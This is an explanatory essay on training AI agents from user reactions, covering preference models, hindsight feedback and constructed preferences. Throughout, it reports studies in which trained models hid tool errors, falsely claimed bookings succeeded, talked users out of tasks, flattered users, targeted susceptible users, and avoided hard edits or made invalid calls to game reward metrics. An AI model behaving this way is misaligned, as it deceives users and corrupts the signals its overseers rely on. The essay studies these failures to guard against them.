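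Regret training may also have helped people understand the task itself. Only 1 of its 11 participants failed the researchers' checks, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other groups, and the labels of the 10 who passed fitted partial return better than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that better understanding can't be the whole explanation, because then one group's labels would have fitted both models best, but each model best fitted the labels of the people trained to use it. Their argument seems right, but the size of regret training's effect is less certain.

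The researchers suspect that regret training failed to carry over to the spaceship because it tired people out. The regret group did find it harder to concentrate than the partial return group, but its average difficulty rating was only 2.4 out of 7. Participants may instead have found regret harder to calculate on an unfamiliar map, and they rated themselves worse at it. The training also had less room to improve the labels, because the control group's labels already agreed with regret 72.9% of the time.

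Labels that fit a model better don't always produce a better agent. Training people in partial return made the learned reward functions worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's identifiability problems. In the spaceship task, by contrast, regret training improved the learned reward functions without making the labels fit regret better. With ten people in each group, some of these differences may be due to chance. The significance tests also compare individual labels, although each person gave about 50, so the results are probably less certain than they appear from the test statistics.

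The interface therefore partly determines which preference model fits. For example, an agent could finish a job by asking "Is this the result you wanted?" or "Did the agent make sensible choices?" The first question should lead users to judge the outcome and the second to judge the agent's decisions, but a developer might store both answers as the same thumbs-down. Neither study tested such questions on users of AI agents. Storing the question's wording with each answer would still be sensible, since otherwise a redesigned feedback form could look like a change in what users want.

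### Judging decisions when luck matters

The original delivery task involves no chance, so regret and change in expected return make the same predictions. The results above show that people care about where a segment leads, but they do not show whether people excuse a good decision that turns out badly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the map to test this. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one chosen at random. Entering is worthwhile when the destination is far away, because the van may land much closer, but a mistake when the destination is near. Each group of ten people answered one of three questions. The control question was again "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by regret, the researchers asked which path reflected better decision-making. To encourage them to judge by change in expected return, they asked "Which path do you prefer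 to start with?"

Neither question moved people significantly towards the intended model. The question about decision-making produced slightly fewer labels that agreed with regret than the control question did. The question about starting moved people significantly towards regret, which the researchers had not intended. Perhaps "to start with" made people imagine choosing a path before knowing how it would turn out, which is close to judging the decision, but this is a guess about a surprising result from a small experiment.

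In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same decision as worse when they learned that it had led to a bad result. Later replications also found this *outcome bias*. This bias is a problem for the regret model, which assumes that people leave luck out of their judgements. Asking people explicitly about the quality of a decision may not remove it, because Baron and Hershey's participants were also judging decisions.

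A small amount of outcome bias can reverse a label. As an illustration, take the software update again, which is equally likely to be worth 11 or −10, and so 0.5 on average, against 0 for doing nothing. Suppose that a user judges mostly by regret but gives luck a tenth of its full weight:

score = 0.1 × luck − regret

If the update breaks the program, the luck is −10 − 0.5 = −10.5, so installing it scores −1.05. Doing nothing involves no luck and has a regret of 0.5, so it scores −0.5. The logistic rule predicts that the user will favour the agent's decision to install only 37% of the time, compared with 62% if luck had no weight. If the update works, installing it scores +1.05 and the predicted rate is 82%.

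Averaged over successes and failures, the user favours installing about 60% of the time, so a developer could still identify the better decision from a balanced set of judgements. But people rarely complain about an update that worked. A developer who collects only complaints will mostly see judgements made after bad luck, and an agent trained on them will learn to avoid worthwhile risks. The developer could reduce this problem by asking users about a random sample of jobs, including successful ones, or by asking them to judge a plan before they know its result. Users asked beforehand, however, can't take into account what the agent did.

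### Learning from labels that follow regret

If people's labels follow regret but a developer assumes they follow partial return, the developer will mistake advantages for rewards. Knox and colleagues found that this mistake is harmless if the highest learned advantage in every state is exactly zero, even when the others are inaccurate. In that case, an agent that maximizes the sum of these values over time will make the same choices as one that takes the highest-rated action at each step.

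They confirmed this on 90 small maps by subtracting the highest number in each state from all the numbers there. For example, if the learned numbers for two actions are 0.3 and −1.7, they become 0 and −2. The preferred action stays the same, but the agent no longer gets a spurious reward of 0.3 each time it passes through that state. After this change, the two ways of choosing actions performed identically.

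Knox and colleagues nevertheless advise against making this correction routinely. If the labels follow partial return, the 0.3 may be a real reward, and removing it could change which policy is best. They prefer adding the imaginary zero-reward steps, which doesn't require the developer to assume either model.

Mistaking advantages for rewards can help agents learn, because an advantage shows immediately whether an action was good, while a reward may arrive many steps later. In simulations on 100 maps, agents learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true rewards.

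Where the highest numbers are not zero, the errors can add up over a long job. A coding agent could then keep polishing a finished program, or stop before the program runs. This matters less for a chat model whose developers treat each reply as a separate task, because the errors don't add up from one reply to the next.

Another option is to avoid estimating rewards altogether. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain, Hejna and colleagues derived *contrastive preference learning* from the regret model in 2023. It adjusts the agent's policy directly to fit people's choices between segments. It relies on a form of reinforcement learning in which better actions get exponentially higher probabilities. There, an action's advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it. The learner can therefore replace the unknown advantages with probabilities that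 it already has:

P(1 over 2) = σ( α × [sum of log π(a | s) in segment 1 − sum of log π(a | s) in segment 2] )

Here α is a positive constant. Suppose α is 1 and the policy gives the two actions in segment 1 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and those in segment 2 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The sums differ by log(0.25/0.05), or about 1.6, so the predicted chance that the person prefers segment 1 is 83%. If the person chooses segment 2, training makes its actions more likely relative to those in segment 1. This resembles direct preference optimisation, but it compares sequences of actions instead of whole texts.

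The method avoids the regret model's main computational difficulty because the learner never has to recalculate state values for each new estimate of the rewards. However, it produces only a policy, with no separate estimate of what the user values. If archived drafts became easy to find, the agent could not use such an estimate to work out that archiving them was now acceptable.

### A stranger's van

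The delivery experiments also made it unusually easy to work out what people wanted. The researchers told participants how the van moves and tested them on it, so serious misunderstandings were rare in the final data. Users of AI agents take no such test, so their reactions will more often be based on mistaken beliefs.

Marklund and Van Roy designed bootstrapped return to separate such beliefs from people's goals. When both segments start in the same state and the person's expectations are correct, bootstrapped return makes the same predictions as change in expected return. The delivery experiments therefore offer little evidence about how well it handles mistaken beliefs, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left testing the model to future work. Marklund and Van Roy suggest it could also explain ratings of single segments, which would suit users who rate one finished job without comparing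 it to another.

The rewards were also artificial. Participants learned that a coin was worth $1 and a sheep cost $50, then judged a van whose profits they would never receive. Knox and colleagues paid each of them a flat $5. Using known rewards is a sensible way to compare preference models, because the researchers can check every choice against them. It also lets Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions changed how people expressed their preferences without changing the underlying rewards.

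Users haven't been taught what an archived draft is worth. If a user answers differently when an agent asks about its decisions instead of its results, the new question may have drawn out another part of a settled preference, or it may have helped construct a preference the user didn't already have. The delivery experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they supplied the preferences in advance.

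## Reactions that the agent can influence

Unlike the van in the delivery experiments, which couldn't talk to the people who judged it, an AI agent usually describes its own work to the user. It also controls how much of that work the user sees, and often chooses which parts of a job to attempt. All three affect how the user reacts. A reaction is therefore a safe training target only to the extent that the agent has to improve the result to change the reaction.

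In the folder example, the agent could have raised the user's expectations with a cheerful summary saying that everything important was easy to find. It could have hidden the fault by leaving the drafts out of the summary. Or it could have avoided objections by moving only files that nobody would miss and leaving most of the clutter where it was. The user would probably have complained less in all three cases, though the folder would have been no tidier. An agent can learn to do these things without intending to mislead anyone, because training makes whatever came before a good score more likely, whether or not it helped the user.

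### Immediate and hindsight feedback

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop's chatbot wrongly says that the cheapest one has it. The shopper will probably leave the chat satisfied and be disappointed only when the television arrives. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training such a chatbot. One uses *immediate feedback*, which a person gives at the end of the interaction, before knowing its consequences. The other uses *hindsight feedback*, which the person gives after seeing the consequences or a simulation of them.

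The formal definitions differ in only one place. Let *s* be the state of the world when the conversation ends and *z* the user's state of mind, including what they now believe. Let U(s, z) be the total reward the user can expect if the world is in state *s* and they act on *z*. Then

foresight value = average of U(s, z), with *s* drawn from the user's beliefs

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with *s* drawn from a world model

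The chatbot can raise the foresight value of a bad purchase by changing the user's beliefs in conversation. A world model is a program that predicts what will happen, and the chatbot can't change its prediction in this way if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a television with 8K is worth 1 to the shopper, one without it −1, and no purchase 0. The cheapest set doesn't have 8K, but the chatbot claims that it does, and the shopper is 95% convinced. The foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A rather poor world model might give the set a 30% chance of having 8K, for a hindsight value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If an honest chatbot leads the shopper to buy nothing, the value is 0. Immediate feedback therefore rewards the false claim, while hindsight feedback rewards honesty, even though the world model's estimate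 is far from certain.

### The simulated shop

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated shop with ten kinds of product, such as televisions and refrigerators. Each customer chose among three versions of one product or bought nothing. Each version had a description that confirmed, ruled out or left unspecified each of eight possible features. Only the chatbot could read the descriptions, so the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had one essential requirement, and some also wanted the lowest price.

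The researchers trained two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, as chatbots. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and chose which of two shops had given the better service. It supplied 10,000 such comparisons for training. The researchers scored each customer's decision separately, by a measure they called true utility:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying something that fails the essential requirement scores −1.
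- Buying something suitable scores the price of the cheapest suitable version divided by the price paid.

If the shop has two 8K televisions, at $1,438 and $1,860, a customer who needs 8K scores 1 for buying the cheaper one and 0.77 for buying the more expensive one.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. In the worst case, Llama 2 7B ended with an average customer rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase, which is worse than buying nothing, has a negative score, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed.

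That result came from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps generating and scoring new answers as it trains. Direct preference optimisation, which learned from a fixed set of comparisons, did less damage, with a utility of −0.51. PPO may have done more damage because it could keep trying new answers and so find more ways to exploit a faulty score. Training on live users also keeps producing new answers, so it may share this weakness.

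Liang and colleagues then let the simulated customers find out whether their purchase met the requirement before they rated the service. With PPO, this raised the average utility from −0.71 to 0.18 and lowered the average rating from 0.97 to 0.41. A utility of 0.18 is modest, but in some cases no version on sale was suitable, so the best possible score was 0. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when they used the small chatbot model itself to simulate outcomes, so the method doesn't seem to need a very accurate world model. Simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same general pattern.

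### The study with human shoppers

The researchers also recruited 200 people online and assigned half of them to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained on hindsight feedback. Each person received a requirement, asked about features or prices, chose what to do next from prepared answers, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

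| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the chat. A developer comparing those ratings would have picked the worse chatbot by a small margin or called it a tie. The difference appeared only after users knew what they had bought.

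The "regret rate" is based on buyers' choices to return the product, so it is closer to a rate of undos and measures neither felt regret nor the formal regret of the preference models. Returning an imaginary television takes no effort, so this rate probably misses fewer unhappy buyers than a real shop's return rate would.

Liang and colleagues also found that people's first ratings correlated with their true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but found no significant correlation for the one trained on immediate feedback. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Ratings may be informative when a developer first collects them but much less so after several rounds of training on them. A developer therefore can't validate a reaction once, on an untrained model, and then rely on it indefinitely.

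### What the shop leaves out

The shop is good evidence that immediate ratings can be misleading and that learning the facts corrects them. It is weaker evidence that hindsight feedback would improve agents in general, partly because a language model supplied nearly all the judgements. Liang and colleagues compared the model's choices with people's in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each. The model agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But a model with a true agreement rate of only 74% would still match the majority in all ten scenarios about 5% of the time. Comparing the model with the majority also doesn't show how much the 30 people disagreed.

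A more basic limitation is that the researchers fixed every customer's requirement in advance. The prompt told the simulated customer that 8K was an absolute requirement, and the human participants were given their requirements similarly. A real buyer might discover that they can't see the difference between 8K and 4K from their sofa, or that the set is too big for the room. In the experiment, that purchase would still score 1. Customers could learn in hindsight only whether they had got what they asked for, so they could not form preferences on seeing the result. The user in the folder example, by contrast, had no stated requirement about drafts to check.

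In the experiment, the outcome was also unusually clear in hindsight and did not depend on luck. When luck does affect the outcome, outcome bias can make people judge a sound decision harshly after a bad result.

Another difficulty is how long to wait. Liang and colleagues show that if a person sees *N* steps of consequences, the unseen remainder can shift the comparison between two options by at most

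δ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − δ)

where δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for no hindsight steps, about 1.1 for 20 steps and about 0.05 for 50. Hindsight therefore helps reliably only if it covers the period in which the consequences matter. A user who inspects a folder the next morning has some hindsight, but perhaps not enough to know which files they will need next month.

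The chatbot also found a way to do well under hindsight feedback without serving the customer. In one case that the researchers present as a failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, and hindsight confirmed that its racks were adjustable but didn't reveal the cheaper option. The researchers call this partial hindsight, because the customer learns only about the chosen product. Their *oracle* version, which reveals everything, would have exposed the omission, but few users of AI agents get that much information.

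### Faults the user can't see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when people judge an agent while seeing only part of what it did, which they call *partial observability*. In their example, an agent installs graphics drivers by running commands, and it can discard the error messages. A person comparing the logs of two failed installations prefers the one that shows no error.

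In this model, the person averages the value of the histories that could have produced their observations, weighted by how likely each history seems. The result is the value the agent *appears* to have produced. The person then uses the logistic rule to choose between two sets of observations based on their apparent values. If the developer runs ordinary RLHF on these choices, the agent learns to maximise apparent value instead of real value.

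Lang and colleagues define the *overestimation error* as the amount by which apparent value exceeds real value, and the *underestimation error* as the amount by which it falls short. They prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that maximises apparent value but not real value must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification* or both. Deceptive inflation means increasing the overestimation error by making results look better than they are. Overjustification means giving up real value to reduce the underestimation error.

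Suppose that a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, because the user loses more time before discovering it. A trusting user who sees a clean log assumes a 90% chance of success, so the installation appears to be worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 6 = 4.8. Hiding an error lowers the failure's actual value to the user by 1 but raises its apparent value from −5 to 4.8.

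If a suspicious user assumes only a 40% chance of success, a clean log appears to be worth −1.2, even when the installation worked. Suppose the agent can prove its success with a long report. The time spent reading it lowers the real value from 6 to 4, but the apparent value rises from −1.2 to 4, so training favours the report. Suspicion also doesn't stop the agent from hiding errors when the installation fails, since −1.2 is still better than −5.

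These users reason sensibly from what they can see, but their beliefs about a clean log don't depend on how often this particular agent hides errors. Lang and colleagues point out that if a user knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, apparent and real value would agree on average, but they consider that case unrealistic. They also show that a developer who knows what people saw and believed can sometimes recover the real values from the labels, but that in other cases no amount of feedback is enough. For after-the-fact signals, a record of what the user opened, scrolled through or ran may therefore be as important as the reaction itself.

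### Training on simulated ratings

Lang and colleagues mostly worked with theory and small examples. Later in 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). One model was a booking assistant. When it tried to make a booking, its tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings if the assistant mentioned the error.

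After a few rounds of training, the assistant often falsely claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it ignored the error and asked for more details, or suggested that the user might not want to travel, for instance because of the weather. Claiming success hides the error from the user, and discouraging travel avoids the action that the user would have objected to.

The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from learning to falsely claim success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter made the behaviour harder to detect, since advice about the weather looks innocent. Filters worked better in some of the other settings. Mixing in standard safety training data helped little in the setting where users sought therapy-like advice, even when that data made up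 75% of the total.

In that setting, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use and rewarded the model for giving it. When only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, but still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity did not change. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find two with such users, and would find none about 13% of the time.

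The experiment doesn't show how common any of this is. Williams and colleagues trained small models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on conversations of one or two turns, and they designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic, but argue that real harm requires only a few users who reward bad behaviour, since a model can learn to find them during training. This seems right, but a real product has many other sources of training data that encourage different behaviour. They also cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about whether answers and code were correct. That makes it less likely that the effect is limited to simulated users.

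### Work the agent avoids

Cursor retrains its commercial Composer agent on live user sessions in five-hour cycles. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, and Cursor releases the retrained model only if a set of tests shows no significant decline. Because the cycles are short, nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

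Cursor describes two ways in which its agent, Composer, learned to avoid bad scores. The first involved invalid tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so training discouraged Composer's failed attempts but never its invalid calls. Invalid calls therefore became relatively more likely, and Composer began to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

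Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. This problem is harder to fix because Cursor wants the agent to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply, but Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it. Jackson and colleagues don't describe the new function.

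An agent that avoids difficult work can improve the figures that a developer uses to measure progress. Suppose an agent receives 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones. Users keep 90% of its edits on the easy requests and 50% on the hard ones, so 74 of its 100 edits survive. If the agent asks a question instead of editing on 20 of the hard requests, 64 of the remaining 80 edits survive. The survival rate rises from 74% to 80% and the number of rejected edits falls from 26 to 16, even though the agent's edits are no better than before.

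This matters for the gains Cursor reported from its live comparison, since one of them was in the survival of edits. Cursor didn't publish how often each version made edits with those figures. But it knew about the problem and was monitoring the rate, so there is no particular reason to think that avoidance produced the gains. Still, anyone who reports how many edits survive should also report how many the agent attempted and how hard the requests were.

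### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argue that real users also make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will notice when it isn't done. If the reward captures what users want, a model that scores higher must be better, and each attempt to exploit the reward is in effect a bug report.

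That argument depends heavily on its conditional, because an exploit is a case where the reward doesn't capture what users want. Both of Composer's exploits also worked by keeping users' displeasure out of the reward. A user who got a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded the example. When Composer asked an unnecessary question instead, the user had no edit to reject. Cursor says it found this second problem by monitoring, not through complaints.

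Monitoring can also catch such behaviour in simulated training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on simulated coding tasks, where staff watched for unexpected behaviour. The model sometimes began to leave long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal, and Cursor added rewards to correct these habits. In both kinds of training, it helped that someone was watching a behaviour that the existing reward didn't cover.

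Cursor's argument is more convincing for faults that users can see. A program may pass the tests in a simulated task even though a real user would notice that it solves the wrong problem. But the argument is weak for hidden security holes and for agents that persuade users to be satisfied with poor work.

Training on users' ratings may have contributed to a failure in GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model was too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changes to how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI's early assessment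 is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping this behaviour in check, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

Before the release, some expert testers on OpenAI's staff felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a live trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Its pre-release tests did not include one for flattery.

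This doesn't entirely contradict Cursor. OpenAI recognised the problem within days of the full release, while monitoring early use and internal signals that included user feedback. Users helped to expose the fault, although the ratings in the trial had been favourable. Users' objections may be a useful warning even when the average rating is a bad target. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when live trials look good.

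### Ratings in the moment and later regret

Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction assumes that people eventually recognise when an AI system has served them badly. The best evidence on this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude by two researchers from Anthropic and two from outside the company. They looked for conversations with what they call *disempowerment potential*, which could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Language models classified the conversations so that the researchers could analyse them without reading users' messages.

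In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for any one kind of harm. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those on software development. A coding agent therefore probably has fewer occasions to harm users in this way than an assistant that drafts their personal messages.

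Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions. A developer who trained on these ratings without correcting for this would therefore tend to encourage such conversations.

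The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were well below average if users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. Some had asked Claude to write messages to partners or relatives, sent them, and regretted it. The researchers' summaries include phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". A system that learned from edits could easily have counted these messages as successes, because users often sent them with little or no change.

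But ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. Some believed in elaborate conspiracies that the AI had endorsed, and had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result. Most still expressed these beliefs instead of regret. They had lived through at least some of the consequences, but interpreted them through the same false beliefs.

The study compares different conversations instead of following the same people over time, so it can't show that any individual changed their mind. The low ratings are also partly a matter of definition, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by users' expressions of regret. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it's impossible to tell from it which answer the user liked, or how they would have rated a better one. Signs of actual harm were rare in the main sample, at 0.018% of conversations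 for actions and 0.048% for beliefs. Sharma and colleagues think these estimates are probably too low, because people who regret something may never go back to tell the AI.

Replacing users' ratings with a model of good behaviour may not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, selected because they tended to draw out disempowering answers, the model sometimes scored those answers higher than the alternatives.

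These results suggest a limit to hindsight feedback that could not arise in the simulated shop, where customers received a correct account of their purchases from a source other than the chatbot. The user of an AI agent may have only the agent's account of a finished job. If that account is false and the user believes it, asking them again a month later will produce the same approval. To detect the error, a developer needs evidence of the outcome that comes from neither the agent nor the user, such as a test that the agent can't alter or a record kept by the booking system.

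## Stable, discovered and constructed preferences

The user in the folder example saw exactly where the drafts had gone and sincerely objected, and nobody had misled them. But the same user might not mind next month, depending on how the objection arose. It could have arisen in at least five ways, which differ mainly in what was true before the agent touched the folder.

The user may have had a *stable preference* and left it out of the request. A stable preference stays the same when the choice comes up at another time or is worded differently. If asked on any earlier day, this user would have told the agent to leave the drafts alone.

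A *discovered preference* also exists beforehand, but the person can't report it correctly until they have some experience of the result. This user might have said at first that the drafts could be removed with everything else. They learned that they wanted to keep the drafts when they looked for one and couldn't find it, and any other way of learning what the folder is like without its drafts would have taught them the same thing.

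People form a *constructed preference* at the moment of judging, from whatever considerations are then salient. Perhaps the agent's summary listed the drafts first and made the user think of a deadline. If the summary had started with how much clutter the agent had cleared, the same user might have been pleased with the same folder.

In a *change of mind*, one real preference replaces another. This user would have archived the drafts last month, but a colleague has since started asking for them. The "mind changers" in the SWE-chat records, who changed their goals partway through a session, may be examples.

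A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view on the question. If the agent ends its report by asking what it should have done differently, a polite user with no view may mention the drafts just to give an answer.

Suppose a researcher could also ask the user about archiving the drafts before the job, a month after it, and straight after it but with a differently worded summary. The explanations predict different answers.

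| Explanation | Before the job | A month later | Different summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable but unstated | Objects | Objects | Objects |
| Discovered | Unsure or approves | Objects | Objects |
| Constructed | Depends on the wording | Could go either way | May approve |
| Change of mind | Approves | Objects | Objects |
| Non-attitude | Close to random | Close to random | Close to random |

These answers may not distinguish a discovered preference from a change of mind, so the researcher also needs the user's history. Someone who has changed their mind may have archived drafts before and been content with the result, while someone who has just discovered a preference has probably never archived any. A non-attitude is an unlikely explanation for this user, who restored three files without being asked, but a more plausible one for answers on a feedback form.

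A developer normally has none of these observations. Asking users beforehand would also bias their later answers, because a user who has just answered a question about drafts will look out for drafts.

### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

The idea that people build preferences as they go comes largely from experiments with gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. One pair was:

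- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The safer bet is worth 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 on average, and the bigger one is worth 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94. Each of the other pairs also had one bet with good odds and one with a large prize. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each one. Someone with a fixed value for each bet should ask more for the bet they chose. The table shows what the students did, as a percentage of all their choices.

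| | Asked more for the safer bet | Asked more for the bigger bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the bigger bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students had chosen the safer bet, they put a higher price on the bigger one 83% of the time. This is a *preference reversal*. When they had chosen the bigger bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time. Carelessness would produce reversals in both directions, so it can't be the main cause. The students weren't indifferent either, since they rated their preferences just as strong in the pairs they later reversed as in the ones they didn't.

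Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the pattern by suggesting that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down for the odds, but not far enough. On average, the students asked $3.56 more than the bigger bets were worth and 7 cents less than the safer ones were. A choice between two bets has no such starting number, so the odds count for more. When another group named buying prices, which people tend to keep lower, the reversal rate after choosing the safer bet fell to 51%.

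A third experiment was designed to get the most careful judgements possible. Fourteen students took part one at a time, playing for real winnings on a roulette wheel. They made each choice and set each price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. In 56% of the cases where they chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the other one. An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records one student who chose the safer of two bets three times. He priced it at 400 points each time and the other at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with both his prices and his choices, he said yes.

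This is a problem for reward learning because the logistic rule treats inconsistency as noise around one fixed value for each option. Such noise can explain why close calls go either way, but not why people tend to choose the safer bet and yet put a higher price on the bigger one. To predict both answers, a model needs information about which question the person was answering.

The effect also appears outside gambling. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, describes a study of two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give more weight to the most important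 feature when they have to choose, perhaps because doing so makes the choice easier to justify.

Users' reactions mix these ways of answering. An undo is a choice between two states, while a star rating scores one of them. A developer could therefore rank the same two agents differently by undos than by ratings, even if everyone was careful, although these experiments don't show how often that happens.

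Slovic uses a joke about three baseball umpires to sum up the possible views of preference. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third view, that people construct their preferences when they choose, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgery or a new job. This is compatible with people having stable preferences about other things, such as keeping their family photographs.

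### The discovered preference hypothesis

Slovic recounts that the reversals remained when two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, ran their own experiments, which they reported in 1979. Many economists had expected the reversals to disappear in a better experiment, and Grether and Plott listed thirteen possible objections, including that people might behave oddly around psychologists.

Plott later took a different view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Under his *discovered preference hypothesis*, people have coherent preferences, but their early choices may not reveal them because unfamiliar tasks leave them prone to biases. With enough practice and enough at stake, they make considered choices that reflect what they wanted all along. On this view, the user in the folder example already minded having drafts archived, and needed only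 some experience of it to find out.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience makes people's choices consistent. Slovic cites two teams that finally eliminated preference reversals, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Sugden (2024) reports that in his group's experiments, violations of the standard theory of rational choice often persisted after repeated, paid experience of the task, including in markets.

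The successful experiments may also support Plott less than they appear to. If people lose money whenever they contradict themselves, they have a reason to become consistent whether or not they had a preference to discover. Better evidence would come from people who gained their experience in different ways. Suppose some users learn about archived drafts by urgently searching for one, and others by working in a tidy folder for months. If both groups end up with the same mix of opinions, discovery is the better explanation. If they still disagree after both groups have had both experiences, how they learned helped form their preferences.

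The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to the hypothesis on other grounds. Plott used preferences to explain sensible choices and psychology to explain only the deviations. Kahneman compared this to a theory of vision that took accurate sight for granted and explained only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue for distance, so studying that mistake helps explain how they judge distance in general. If choices work the same way, a developer can't recover a pure preference by subtracting the biases from a user's reactions.

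Kahneman wrote in emails to Sugden in 2015 that people who give two inconsistent answers can sometimes say which one better represents them. One example concerns someone who has lost either a ticket or the same amount of cash and must decide whether to buy another ticket. People who considered the lost ticket first often said they wouldn't buy, then said they would when they considered the lost cash. Those asked in the opposite order said they would buy in both cases. Most people seemed to regard their answer about the cash as the sounder one.

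Another problem describes the same policy either as saving some lives or as losing the rest. People who saw that their answers conflicted were "dumbfounded", and neither answer felt truer to them. Kahneman described both observations as informal, and Sugden doubts that people have stable views about which of their answers represents them.

Still, this suggests a practical way to tell discovered preferences from constructed ones. A researcher could show the user their objection to the archive alongside their approval of a differently worded account of it, and ask which one they stand by. Giving the same firm answer regardless of the order would be some evidence of a real preference, while a user who is at a loss to answer probably never had one.

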